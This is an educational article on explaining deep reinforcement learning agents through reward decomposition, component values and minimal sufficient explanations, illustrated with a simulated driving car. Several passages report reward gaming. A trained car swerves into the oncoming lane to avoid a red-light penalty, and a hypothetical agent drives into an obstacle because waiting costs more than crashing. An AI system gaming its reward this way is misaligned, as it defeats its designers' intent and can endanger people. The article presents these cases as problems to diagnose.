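# Explaining deep reinforcement learning policies through reward decomposition and prototype representations

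## What is there to explain in a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which let the agent handle inputs as large as a camera image or a map of the surrounding traffic. It has produced agents that beat professional players at board and video games, and researchers now use it to train simulated cars. But nobody can tell why a large network made a decision by reading its weights. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such decisions understandable to people. Two of their methods, reward decomposition and prototype explanation, are based on different ideas of what a person wants to know about an action, and both are easier to follow with some idea of what the agent computes.

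### A small driving agent

A simulated car that drives itself through a town is an example of an agent. Ten times a second, it receives a description of its situation, called the *state*: its speed, its distance from the middle of the lane, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. It responds with an *action*, such as braking, holding its speed or accelerating. The simulator then advances by a tenth of a second and returns a new state and a number called the *reward*.

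Suppose the designer awards up to 1 point per step for progress along the route, 0.2 for a smooth ride, 0.2 for keeping to the lane and 0.1 for saving fuel, and takes away 100 points for a collision. These figures are invented, but the structure is ordinary. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found that most designers simply add the terms up. (Fuel economy is the odd one out, since the reward functions they reviewed ignored it.)

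In a similar recent system, described in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The cars received rewards for reaching waypoints and staying near the lane centre, and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration. At the settings used for testing, a car loses 2 points for hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second and 0.01 points for each tenth of a second of harsh braking, so one such crash carries the same penalty as 20 seconds of harsh braking.

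Sums like this can favor unsafe behavior. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by an obstacle that never moves. If the agent receives a small penalty for each step it stands still, the total penalty for a long wait can exceed the penalty for a crash, and the agent may earn a higher reward by driving into the obstacle. They also point out that a penalty for hard braking, included for comfort, can conflict with safety.

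A sensible driver gives up some progress now to avoid a crash later, so the agent has to look past the next reward. What it tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that, with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about 2 seconds ahead. By the same rule, γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 10 seconds. If the car is going to hit a pedestrian in 3 seconds (30 steps), the 100-point penalty counts as 74 points now under γ = 0.99 but only 21 under γ = 0.95.

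The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Some policies always give the same action for the same state, while others assign probabilities to the actions and sample one. The *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of future reward after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, such as whether the pedestrian steps out. If the small car drove perfectly forever, it would earn 1.5 points a step, for a return of 150 at γ = 0.99, so its Q-values are below 150.

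### How the network learns its values

A table of Q-values would need a row for every possible traffic situation. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which became famous in 2015 for outplaying people at various Atari games, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and puts out one Q-value per action. After every step the agent stores what happened: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Training draws random batches from this store and moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

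target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next state, so the target is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Say the car brakes and earns 0.9 points, and the highest Q-value in the next state is 120. At γ = 0.99, the target is 0.9 + 0.99 × 120 = 119.7. If the network's estimate for braking was 118, training raises it a little. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

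In DQN, the next-state values in the target come from an older, frozen copy of the network (the target network), because otherwise the target would change every time the network was updated. The estimates still tend to be too high, because the target uses the largest of several noisy estimates, which is often too high by chance. *Reinforcement Learning* lists several partial remedies for this problem. Q-values are predictions, so an explanation built from them inherits their errors.

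Picking the highest Q-value is easy with three actions. A steering angle can take any value in a range, and then there is no short list to run through. As Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explain, researchers turned to methods that learn the policy directly, and many of these have an *actor-critic* design. The actor is the network that outputs the action. The critic is the learned network that estimates values, and during training its estimates push the actor towards actions that do better than average for that state. (The two can share most of their layers, as they do in the Tartu cars.)

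A DQN agent acts on its Q-values, so they are part of the cause of every action. In an actor-critic agent, the actor alone produces the action once training is over. The critic's values are predictions about that action and need not reflect what caused the actor to produce it. Some critics estimate only the value of a state, not of each action in it, so they cannot compare braking with holding speed.

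### What one number hides

A small car is approaching a crossing. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and the road bends sharply just past the crossing. The Q-value is 118 for braking and 112 for holding speed, so the car brakes.

An engineer looking at these numbers learns only that braking scores six points higher. The difference could be eight points for avoiding a collision penalty minus two for lost progress. It could also be seven points for comfort, because slowing now makes for a gentler turn at the bend, minus one for lost progress. Cars with these two breakdowns would behave identically on this road, but without the bend, the second may well not brake for the pedestrian.

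*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a racing game. When the agent swerves, it may be getting closer to the goal or avoiding an obstacle, and the Q-values do not show which. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem in terms of costs and benefits. A person can compare two Q-values to see how strongly the agent prefers one action, but cannot see the costs and benefits behind the preference because each Q-value combines them into a single number.

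Without better tools, engineers watch recordings and guess. Sisask and colleagues manually reviewed 110 red-light violations by one of their agents. Most seemed to come from a mismatch between the rules of their own simulator and those of the test simulator. In about 16 per cent, the car had avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. That explanation is good, but finding it took a lot of work after the fact.

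Engineers can use reward decomposition or prototypes instead of guessing. Reward decomposition shows which rewards the agent expects. The designer keeps the parts of the reward separate during training, so the network estimates a value for each, and the engineer can see whether the six points come from collisions or from comfort. Prototype methods show which known situation the present state resembles by comparing it with a few example states that a person can look at, such as "pedestrian about to cross" or "entering a sharp bend". *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) describes an agent that is "forced to use human-friendly prototypes in its decisions".

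Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. A large collision term does not show whether the danger is the pedestrian or a parked van, and a close match with a pedestrian example does not show how much penalty the agent expects to avoid.

### Why heat maps answer neither question

The most common way to explain a single action is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the agent's input image with the brightest colour on the parts that most affect the output. This method uses neither reward decomposition nor prototypes. A saliency map can be made by blurring a small patch of the image, measuring how much the network's output changes, and repeating this across the whole image. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of the 54 works that explained an action by the importance of parts of the input, 32 used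 saliency maps. Only 10 works explained actions through reward.

Suppose the saliency map for the braking car highlights the pedestrian. The pedestrian evidently affects the output, but the map would look the same whether the network had learned that pedestrians mean a likely collision or that they stand at crossings, which tend to come before uncomfortable stops. The map also doesn't show which earlier situation the agent is treating this one like. Anderson and colleagues had to describe both kinds of display to people with no training in AI. They told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", while bars showing the separate reward values were the AI's prediction of its future score.

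People can read more into saliency maps than the maps support. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. Saliency maps of trained agents often highlight the tunnel, which could suggest that the agent has learned to aim there. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this interpretation in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They mirrored the brick pattern so that the tunnel appeared on the other side, and in a second version they mirrored the ball and paddle as well. If the agent aimed at tunnels, the maps should have highlighted the new tunnel about as strongly, but they did not.

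They also collected 46 claims that researchers had made about agents based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only 3 of them. They advised using the maps to find hypotheses, which then need to be tested separately. That seems right, and the maps are still useful for that purpose. For example, a map that didn't highlight the pedestrian at all would be a very good reason to examine the car more closely.

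### Kinds of explanation, and how to judge them

Researchers classify explanations in two ways, both of which Saulières traces through earlier surveys. A *local* explanation concerns one choice, such as why the car braked at this crossing, while a *global* explanation describes the whole policy, for example that the car slows for anything within 20 metres of its path. Explanations can also be *intrinsic*, when the policy has a form that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, or *post-hoc*, when they are added to an agent that has already learned.

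Reward decomposition mostly gives local explanations. It is hard to classify as either interpretable by design or post hoc, because the designer has to set it up before training, but the networks that make the estimates remain opaque. Prototype methods are also hard to classify. Kenny and colleagues call their agent "interpretable-by-design", although they add the interpretable part to an already trained network.

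One common way to explain an agent after training is to train a simple model, perhaps a decision tree, to copy its actions, and then explain the copy. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn that such an explanation is about the copy, not the original policy. The usual check is *fidelity*, which is how often the copy picks the same action as the agent. If the two agree in 970 of 1,000 states, fidelity is 97 per cent.

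*Faithfulness* is a stricter requirement because the explanation has to state the real causes of the agent's action. The standard definition comes from research on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper argues that confusing the two is dangerous and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

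Researchers don't use the terms "fidelity" and "faithfulness" consistently. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats them as one measure and tests it by removing whatever the explanation marks as critical, to see whether the agent's performance drops. But an explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful. For example, the car might brake because of pedestrians, while a copy of it brakes because of the white stripes of the crossing. If pedestrians appear only at crossings and every crossing has a pedestrian, the copy matches the car's every action but gives a false explanation of why the car brakes. The error would go unnoticed until someone stepped into the road away from a crossing.

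Fidelity is also far easier to measure than faithfulness, because it only requires counting matching actions. No one can directly observe a network's reasons and compare them with the explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, researchers still rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary by task and model.

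## How can a value estimate be split by source of reward?

The braking car's Q-value of 118 combines all the reward the agent expects. For reward decomposition, the simulator returns a list of rewards at each step instead of one number, for example 0.8 for progress, 0.2 for lane-keeping, 0.1 for comfort, 0.1 for fuel and 0 for collisions. Each entry is a *reward component*, and the components add up to the total reward. The agent learns a separate *component value* for each one, which is the part of the Q-value that comes from that component.

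The change to the simulator is often small. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) worked with eight standard test environments whose code already calculated the reward terms separately but returned only their sum, so they just had to expose the terms.

### Why the parts add up

Write R_c(s, a) for the reward from component c, so that the total reward R is the sum of all the R_c. E stands for the average over possible futures, and Σ for a sum over time steps t or components c. For an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy:

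Q(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) ]

= E[ Σ_t γᵗ Σ_c R_c(s_t, a_t) ]

= Σ_c E[ Σ_t γᵗ R_c(s_t, a_t) ]

= Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The second line replaces the reward with its components. The third uses linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Each of these averages is, by definition, the Q-value for a single reward component, called the component value Q_c.

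Suppose the small car holds its speed towards the crossing. Nine times out of ten the pedestrian does not step out, and the car earns 60 points of progress. One time in ten the pedestrian steps out, and the car earns 10 points of progress and loses 100 for the collision. The average return is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (10 − 100) = 45. The progress value is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 and the collision value is 0.1 × (−100) = −10, which also add up to 45. They add up even though a crash ends the trip and so reduces progress, because linearity of expectation does not require progress and collisions to be independent.

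The proof requires a fixed policy because every component must be averaged over the same futures, the ones that policy produces. If the progress value were calculated for a car that overtakes a parked van, and the collision value for a car that waits behind it, their sum would not be the value of either behavior.

Two milder conditions are that the components share a discount factor and that the reward is a sum of them (a single point for winning a game has no named parts to separate). Each component can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state.

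The components can also carry weights. An engineer who doubles the weight on collisions can immediately recalculate the existing policy's Q-values by doubling the collision values. But as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, the recalculated values do not show what to expect from an agent retrained with the new weights. That agent would drive differently, which would lead to different outcomes.

### Three ways to train the parts

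An agent that is still learning does not have a fixed policy. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, updates its estimates using the best action in the next state, and with several components it is no longer obvious what "best" means. Braking may be best for collisions while holding speed is best for progress. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three methods, which all use the same form of target for each component c:

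target for c = r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward just received from component c, and s′ is the next state. The methods differ only in how they choose the next action a′.

| Method | Next action a′ in the target for c | What Q_c comes to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The action with the highest Q_c | Reward c for an agent that pursues only c |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | Reward c under the policy used in training |
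| Decomposed-reward Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the highest sum of component values | Reward c under the best policy for the total reward |

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced HRA to speed up learning rather than to provide explanations. The value of one piece of fruit in a maze depends almost entirely on where the fruit and the agent are, so a network can learn it more easily than the value of everything in the maze. The HRA network has one set of outputs, called a head, for each reward component. The agent adds up the heads' values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. In the basic version, though, each head learns as if its own component were the only reward.

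This can make the agent choose the worse action. Suppose an agent can choose "exit", which gives 7 points of reward A and 7 points of reward B, or "go on", which leads to a fork. One branch of the fork gives 10 points of A, the other gives 10 points of B, and the agent can take only one of them. With no discounting, exiting is worth 14 and going on is worth 10. Under HRA, the A value and the B value of going on are both 10, because each is computed as if the agent will take the branch with that reward. The sum is 20, so the agent goes on and collects 10. More training would not help, because each component value is already correct for an agent that maximizes only that reward.

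Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the error always goes in the same direction. Adding up separate maxima can never give less than the maximum of the sums:

Σ_c max Q_c(s′, a′) ≥ max Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

HRA therefore overestimates states in which different components favour different actions, and the agent may prefer such a state to any actual reward. Suppose two goals worth 3 and 2 points are each one step away, and reaching either ends the episode. Going for the larger goal is worth 3. If the agent stands still, both goals remain one step away, so at γ = 0.99 HRA's estimate for standing still is 0.99 × 3 + 0.99 × 2 = 4.95. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent never moves. Laroche and colleagues call these states *attractors*. They found one in a simplified Pac-Man game, where an agent with γ = 0.9 went straight to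 the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4 it played almost perfectly, because distant fruit added little to the value estimates.

HRA's best-known result came from a different version, in which each head estimated the reward the agent would get if it moved at random from then on. With this version, van Seijen and colleagues scored 25,304 points in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, against 15,693 for a human player. The heads' values do add up correctly because a random policy is a fixed policy, but they are an odd basis for explaining an agent that does not move at random. They also exaggerate danger. When only a few pellets were left, the ghost values outweighed all the others and the agent had difficulty finishing levels. The designers fixed this by rescaling the values of the point-scoring heads, which raised the score, but the final numbers no longer added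 up to an expected return.

Researchers have still used the basic version to explain agents. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained highway-driving and Pac-Man agents with HRA, updating each head individually, and showed people the component values as bars. They checked that the highway agent learned about as well as one without separate components, but an agent can drive well and still have misleading bars. Although the bars show the values that decided the action, those values may be inaccurate predictions of the rewards that will follow.

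Decomposed SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) avoids HRA's mistake by using the same next action in every component's target, the one the agent actually takes. All the components then describe the same behaviour, so their values add up to the total value. The method comes from Q-decomposition, a 2003 design in which several simple learners, each with its own reward, send their values to a central arbitrator that picks the action with the highest sum.

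An agent in training sometimes acts at random to discover what other actions do, and these random moves affect the values. Suppose an agent walking along the edge of a cliff has four possible moves, one of which takes it over the edge and loses it 10 points. If it moves at random 10 per cent of the time, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at each step, so the cliff value includes an expected loss of 0.25 points for each step along the edge. The finished agent, which no longer moves at random, would never fall. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that exploring less does not solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn them.

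Decomposed-reward Q-learning, or drQ, uses the action that is best for the total:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

target for c = r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

At the fork, both branches total 10, so continuing is worth 10 whichever branch the agent would take. The agent exits and collects 14.

Suppose the small car has just earned 0.5 points for progress. In the next state, braking has a progress value of 80 and a collision value of −1, for a total of 79. Holding speed has a progress value of 90 and a collision value of −20, for a total of 70. drQ uses braking for both targets because it has the higher total. The progress target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.7 and the collision target is 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, which add up to about 78.7. HRA would use the 90 from holding speed and the −1 from braking, so its targets would add up to about 88.6, even though the car can't do both at once.

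Juozapaitis and colleagues took the drQ update from earlier work on teams of cooperating agents, treating each reward component as a member of the team. Laroche and colleagues had already applied the same idea to a single agent under the name "empathic" planning. They proved that the summed values lead to the best policy if every component has access to the full state. If a component has access to only part of the state, it cannot determine the agent's next action, and the guarantee no longer holds. Much of HRA's learning speed comes from giving each head less of the state as input, so there is a trade-off between fast learning and component values that can explain the agent.

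An explanation also needs each component value to be right, not just their sum. Juozapaitis and colleagues added a proof that drQ's component values converge to the true component values of the optimal policy. It requires the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate. The total behaves as in ordinary Q-learning, so existing proofs cover it. The components are harder because the action estimated to be best keeps changing early in training, and their targets change with it. The proof shows that the updates become well behaved after a finite number of steps. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough, the best action in each state stops changing, and the components are then learning the values of a fixed policy.

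The theorem covers only tables, which have a separate entry for every state and action. For larger problems, the same researchers built drDQN, a deep version with a network for each component, though the networks can share their early layers. Training works as in DQN, except that the frozen copy of the networks selects the action with the highest summed value and supplies each component's value for that action. If the episode has ended, the target is the last reward. No theorem guarantees that these networks learn the correct component values.

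### When two actions are equally good

The convergence theorem refers to *the* optimal policy, but there may be more than one. At the fork, the A and B branches both yield a reward of 10, so taking either is optimal. The total value of going on is 10, but its component values could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or anything in between.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied the common practice of breaking such ties at random. The values for earlier states become averages over the tied actions. In the fork example, the agent would value going on at 5 points of A and 5 points of B, and a bar chart of these values would wrongly suggest that a single trip could earn an even mixture.

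Mixing the two branches does not affect the choice of action for an agent that adds up its components, because every mixture has the same total. An agent that combines its rewards non-linearly can choose a worse action. In one example from Vamplew and colleagues, two tied outcomes with rewards (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1) each had a utility of 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), had a utility of only 5, so the agent chose an alternative with a utility of 7. Breaking ties consistently reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

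Exact ties are probably rare in tasks like driving, but near-ties must be common. If passing an obstacle on the left is worth almost the same as passing it on the right, small errors in the network can switch the preferred side back and forth during training. The total value barely changes, but the component values may alternate between two quite different sets of rewards and penalties. An engineer could check for this by training the agent several times and comparing the component values.

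### A test with known answers

Component values are hard to check because the correct values are unknown for most agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore built Cliffworld, a grid small enough to solve exactly. It contains cliffs (−10 points), gold bars (+10), a monster, and two treasures worth 1 and 15 points. (The paper gives the monster's penalty as 20 points in one place and 2 in another.) The agent moves north, south, east or west, and an episode ends when it reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy goes around and along a range of cliffs to the larger treasure.

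They trained agents with drDQN and with deep versions of decomposed SARSA and HRA. Each reward type had its own linear network, whose input marked the agent's square on the grid. At various points in training, they used the rules of the grid to calculate the exact component values of the policy the agent was following, then measured how far the learned values were from these on average.

For drDQN and decomposed SARSA, the difference between the learned and exact component values fell to nearly zero, and both methods found the best policy. The effect of exploration on SARSA's values, a concern in theory, hardly mattered here. HRA's component values stayed far from the exact ones, and its policy failed.

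The HRA agent failed in a square directly below a treasure, where it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ran out. Its component values show why. The treasure values were similar for all four moves, since the agent could still go up and take the treasure after bumping into the wall. But the three moves other than up also had a gold value, because an agent pursuing only gold could still collect it afterward, whereas moving up would end the episode.

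This is an attractor of the kind Laroche and colleagues described, and even a small gold value can create one. If the treasure is the one worth 15 points, bumping into the wall delays it by a step and reduces its value to 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, a loss of 0.15. Any gold value above 0.15 outweighs that loss. At this discount factor, a single gold bar is worth more than that even from 400 steps away.

The results agree with the theory and are good evidence against using HRA for explanations, but they are weaker evidence for drDQN. A linear network that receives only the agent's square is equivalent to a table, since each square has its own weights, so Cliffworld tests the method where the theorem already applies. The main version of the grid was also deterministic, although the researchers report similar results with random movement. Driving in traffic with a large network is a much harder case,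 and there are no exact component values to check the estimates against.

### Component critics

Everything so far assumes an agent that picks from a short list of actions. In an actor-critic agent, which can also handle steering angles, the designer splits the critic, and this is fairly simple. MacGlashan and colleagues, who worked at Sony AI, give a recipe in three steps:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component instead of a single output.
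2. Train each output with the method's usual update, using only that component's reward.
3. Add the outputs together before using them to improve the actor.

An actor-critic method avoids the problem of the ambiguous best action because its critic estimates the value of the actor's current policy. The actor supplies one next action, and all the components use it.

The researchers applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that also rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied, and treated this bonus as one more component. The plain recipe performed considerably worse than ordinary SAC. They traced part of the problem to SAC's use of the lower of two critics' estimates, which guards against overestimation. Suppose one critic predicts 60 for progress and −10 for collisions, a total of 50, and the other predicts 55 and −2, a total of 53. Taking the lower number for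 each component gives 55 − 10 = 45, which is less than either critic's total. The fix is to use all the component values from the critic with the lower total, here 60 and −10, which also keeps the components consistent with each other.

The other difficulty is that several outputs share one network, so an update that improves one can make another worse. In Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, the agent rarely fell, so the critic had few examples of an episode ending. Its component estimates for those moments had large errors, which destabilised the whole network. Ordinary SAC may be less affected because errors of opposite sign partly cancel when the rewards are added. MacGlashan and colleagues solved the problem with CAGrad, a method that adjusts each update so that no component's error dominates.

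With both changes, the split agent slightly outperformed ordinary SAC across the eight environments, but it trained more slowly. In one walking task, ordinary SAC trained at 174 steps per second, the split version at 142, and the split version with CAGrad at 26. The paper suggests that a faster way of calculating the CAGrad updates could narrow the gap.

Roboticists have since used component critics to help agents learn. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives the critic one output per reward component and estimates separately for each component whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. When two components' updates to the actor conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the lower-priority update. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a critic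 for real robots that has one head for the overall task and one for grasping, and combines their values using an adjustable weight. Both designs produce component values, though neither is meant as an explanation.

How much those values explain depends on the method. The critic in the 2025 robot system estimates values only for states, so its estimates can't be used to compare two actions directly. MacGlashan and colleagues add that some methods train the actor mainly on the rewards it actually received, which weakens the link between the critic's values and the actor's decisions.

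### Component values for an agent already trained

Many agents are already trained, and their owners don't want to retrain them. Because the additive split holds for any fixed policy, the owners can still estimate the component values by running the agent and recording the reward from each source. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) develops this approach for agents that control computer networks.

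One of their test agents chooses the picture quality of an online video, a few seconds at a time. Its reward rises with quality and falls when the quality changes or the video freezes. Another agent sets how fast a computer sends data, and its reward has components for throughput, delay and lost data. What happens next in both tasks depends on internet traffic, which nobody can simulate well, so the researchers replayed recorded traffic instead.

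In each run, the agent starts from a state, takes an action and then follows its usual policy while the program adds up the discounted reward from each component. A separate network learns to predict these sums from the action and the agent's internal features of the state, which are easier to learn from than the raw state. Some runs begin with an exploratory action before returning to the policy, so that the network also learns about actions the agent avoids. This matches the definition of a Q-value, which allows any first action and assumes the agent follows its policy afterward.

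Patel and colleagues tested the predictions on traffic that was not in the network's training data. They compared CrystalBox with two methods that estimate component values by simulating from the current state with traffic drawn from the recordings. CrystalBox had the lowest error for all three components of both agents, for the actions the agents took and for alternative actions. It produced estimates in under 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250.

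The predictions could explain behaviour that a list of important inputs could not. The video agent chose medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although the recent histories were very similar. LIME, a common method for ranking inputs by importance, gave much the same ranking both times. The component values showed that high quality would probably cause stalling in the first case but not in the second. CrystalBox's advantage as a warning system was less clear. It detected most long stalls, while the simulations detected none, but the simulations detected more of the large changes in quality and also raised more false alarms.

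The researchers also tried training the predictor together with the data-sending agent. Giving the predictor more weight in training made the agent perform worse without improving the predictions, while giving it less weight restored the agent's performance but made the predictions worse. They think this happened because the agent's policy kept changing, which changed the values the predictor had to learn.

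The method still needs a reward with separate terms, and a finished agent's reward code may return only their total. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the reward code to return each component with a name. A person would need to check that the new components add up to the original reward.

A drQ agent uses its component values to choose actions, but the agent that CrystalBox explains does not use CrystalBox's predicted values. Those values describe what is likely to follow from an action, which the agent may have chosen for some other reason.

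CrystalBox also works best when rewards arrive at every step, as they do in video streaming. Patel and colleagues warn that rare rewards would make its estimates much less reliable. A competent car rarely receives the collision penalty. If the small car crashes in one run out of 10,000, its true collision value is about −0.01 before discounting, but nine out of ten batches of 1,000 runs would contain no crash and give an estimate of zero.

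## How do component values explain a single choice?

Someone who questions an agent's decision usually wants a comparison, such as why the car braked instead of keeping its speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one action's component values from the other's and call the resulting list a *reward difference explanation*, or RDX. If the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s, the entry for component c is:

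Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive entry is a reason for a₁, and a negative entry is a reason against it. The entries add up to the difference between the two Q-values, so the list accounts for the whole preference.

Suppose a van pulls out ahead of the small car. If the car keeps its speed, it may hit the van and will probably have to swerve over the lane marking. Braking is uncomfortable and reduces progress. In this invented example, every component except progress is a penalty, so its best possible value is 0.

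| Component | Braking | Keeping speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Lane-keeping | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Fuel | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Comfort | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Progress | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Total | 1 | −2 | +3 |

Braking scores 3 points more, so the car brakes. The last column is the RDX, which is usually shown as a bar chart. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a real example from the Atari game Gopher, where the agent preferred moving left to moving left while firing. The difference was +0.396 for the gopher component and −0.047 for the ground component, so the preference came from the gopher component.

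### The shortest sufficient list

Five bars are easy to read, but some agents have many more reward components. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the video game Dota 2, where one agent's reward was the sum of more than ten. They therefore proposed a shorter form, the *minimal sufficient explanation*, or MSX. It consists of a small set of reasons for the action, MSX⁺, and a small set of reasons against it, MSX⁻:

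d = Σ |Δ_c| over all components with a negative difference

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of components whose differences add up to more than d

v = the total of MSX⁺ minus its smallest member

MSX⁻ = the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than v

The number d is the *disadvantage*, the total of everything that speaks against the action. A simple greedy procedure finds both sets:

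1. Add up the sizes of the negative differences. For the car, d = 3 + 4 = 7.
2. Take the positive differences from the largest down until their total exceeds d. Collision gives 5, which is too little. Collision and lane-keeping give 9, so these two form MSX⁺.
3. Remove the smallest member of MSX⁺ to get v, the *just-insufficient advantage*. Here, v = 9 − 4 = 5.
4. Take the negative differences from the largest down until their total exceeds v. Progress gives 4, which is too little. Progress and comfort give 7, so these two form MSX⁻.

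The car brakes because a lower risk of collision and better lane-keeping outweigh the lost progress and comfort. The explanation omits fuel because braking would still be the better choice without it. The procedure always finds a smallest set because no other two differences, for example, can add up to more than the two largest. If several sets of the same size would do, the explanation is by definition the one with the largest total, with any remaining ties broken alphabetically.

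MSX⁻ shows why MSX⁺ could not be any shorter. Without lane-keeping, braking would have only the 5 points from collision in its favor, and the 7 points against it from progress and comfort would outweigh them. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* defines only the positive set. This makes the explanation shorter, but a reader would not learn that braking has any drawbacks.

The definition has a flaw when every difference is positive. The disadvantage is then 0, and an empty set also sums to 0, which is not greater than 0, so MSX⁺ must keep one reason, the largest. MSX⁻ has no solution because there are no negative differences to choose from. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead write that both sets are empty in this case, meaning that the agent considers a₁ better in every respect. Software that computes an MSX should check for all-positive differences first.

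The MSX is sometimes as long as the full list of component differences. MSX⁺ can leave out a positive reason only if the gap between the two Q-values is larger than the smallest positive difference. In the example, the gap is 3 and the fuel difference is 1, so MSX⁺ can omit fuel. If harsher braking changed the comfort difference from −3 to −5.5, the gap would shrink to 0.5 and the MSX would contain all five components. The MSX therefore helps least with close decisions, which are often the ones an engineer wants to understand. It also doesn't shorten the explanation for the Gopher agent, whose two differences are both needed.

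### Where the idea came from

The MSX is adapted from a method in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009). That method was designed to explain recommendations from planning programs, which calculate the best policy from known probabilities instead of learning it by trial and error. One of their programs advised students on which courses to take, and another decided when to prompt people with dementia who were washing their hands.

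A policy's value is a sum over situations. Each term is a situation's reward multiplied by the expected number of times the situation will occur, with later occurrences counting for less. One method explains a choice by listing a few of these terms in fixed sentence patterns. For example, when a program that gives handwashing prompts recommended doing nothing, the explanation was that this would lead to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times, more than any other action would, and to a step without a prompt about 12.71 times, as many as any other action would. The second number can exceed 1 because the program may give no prompt at many steps.

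The method sorts the terms by how much each one matters and includes them one by one until the recommended action provably beats every alternative. For each term it leaves out, it assumes the lowest possible reward:

guaranteed value = Σ (included terms) + Σ (expected occurrences × lowest reward) over omitted terms

If the guaranteed value exceeds the Q-value of every other action, the list is sufficient. The lists were still fairly short. Khan and colleagues generated explanations for 382 random starting states in handwashing, and none needed more than 6 of the 19 possible terms. Close decisions generally took more terms here too. In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent as much as the best when one term was enough, and 81 per cent when the explanation needed two.

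Students who tried the course adviser kept asking why one action was better than another, often the one they preferred, so Khan and colleagues filled in the same sentences for the student's choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues built their version around comparing two actions, so an explanation only has to show why a₁ is better than a₂, not why it is better than every other action. They also replaced the expected occurrences with component values, which can be learned without knowing the probabilities.

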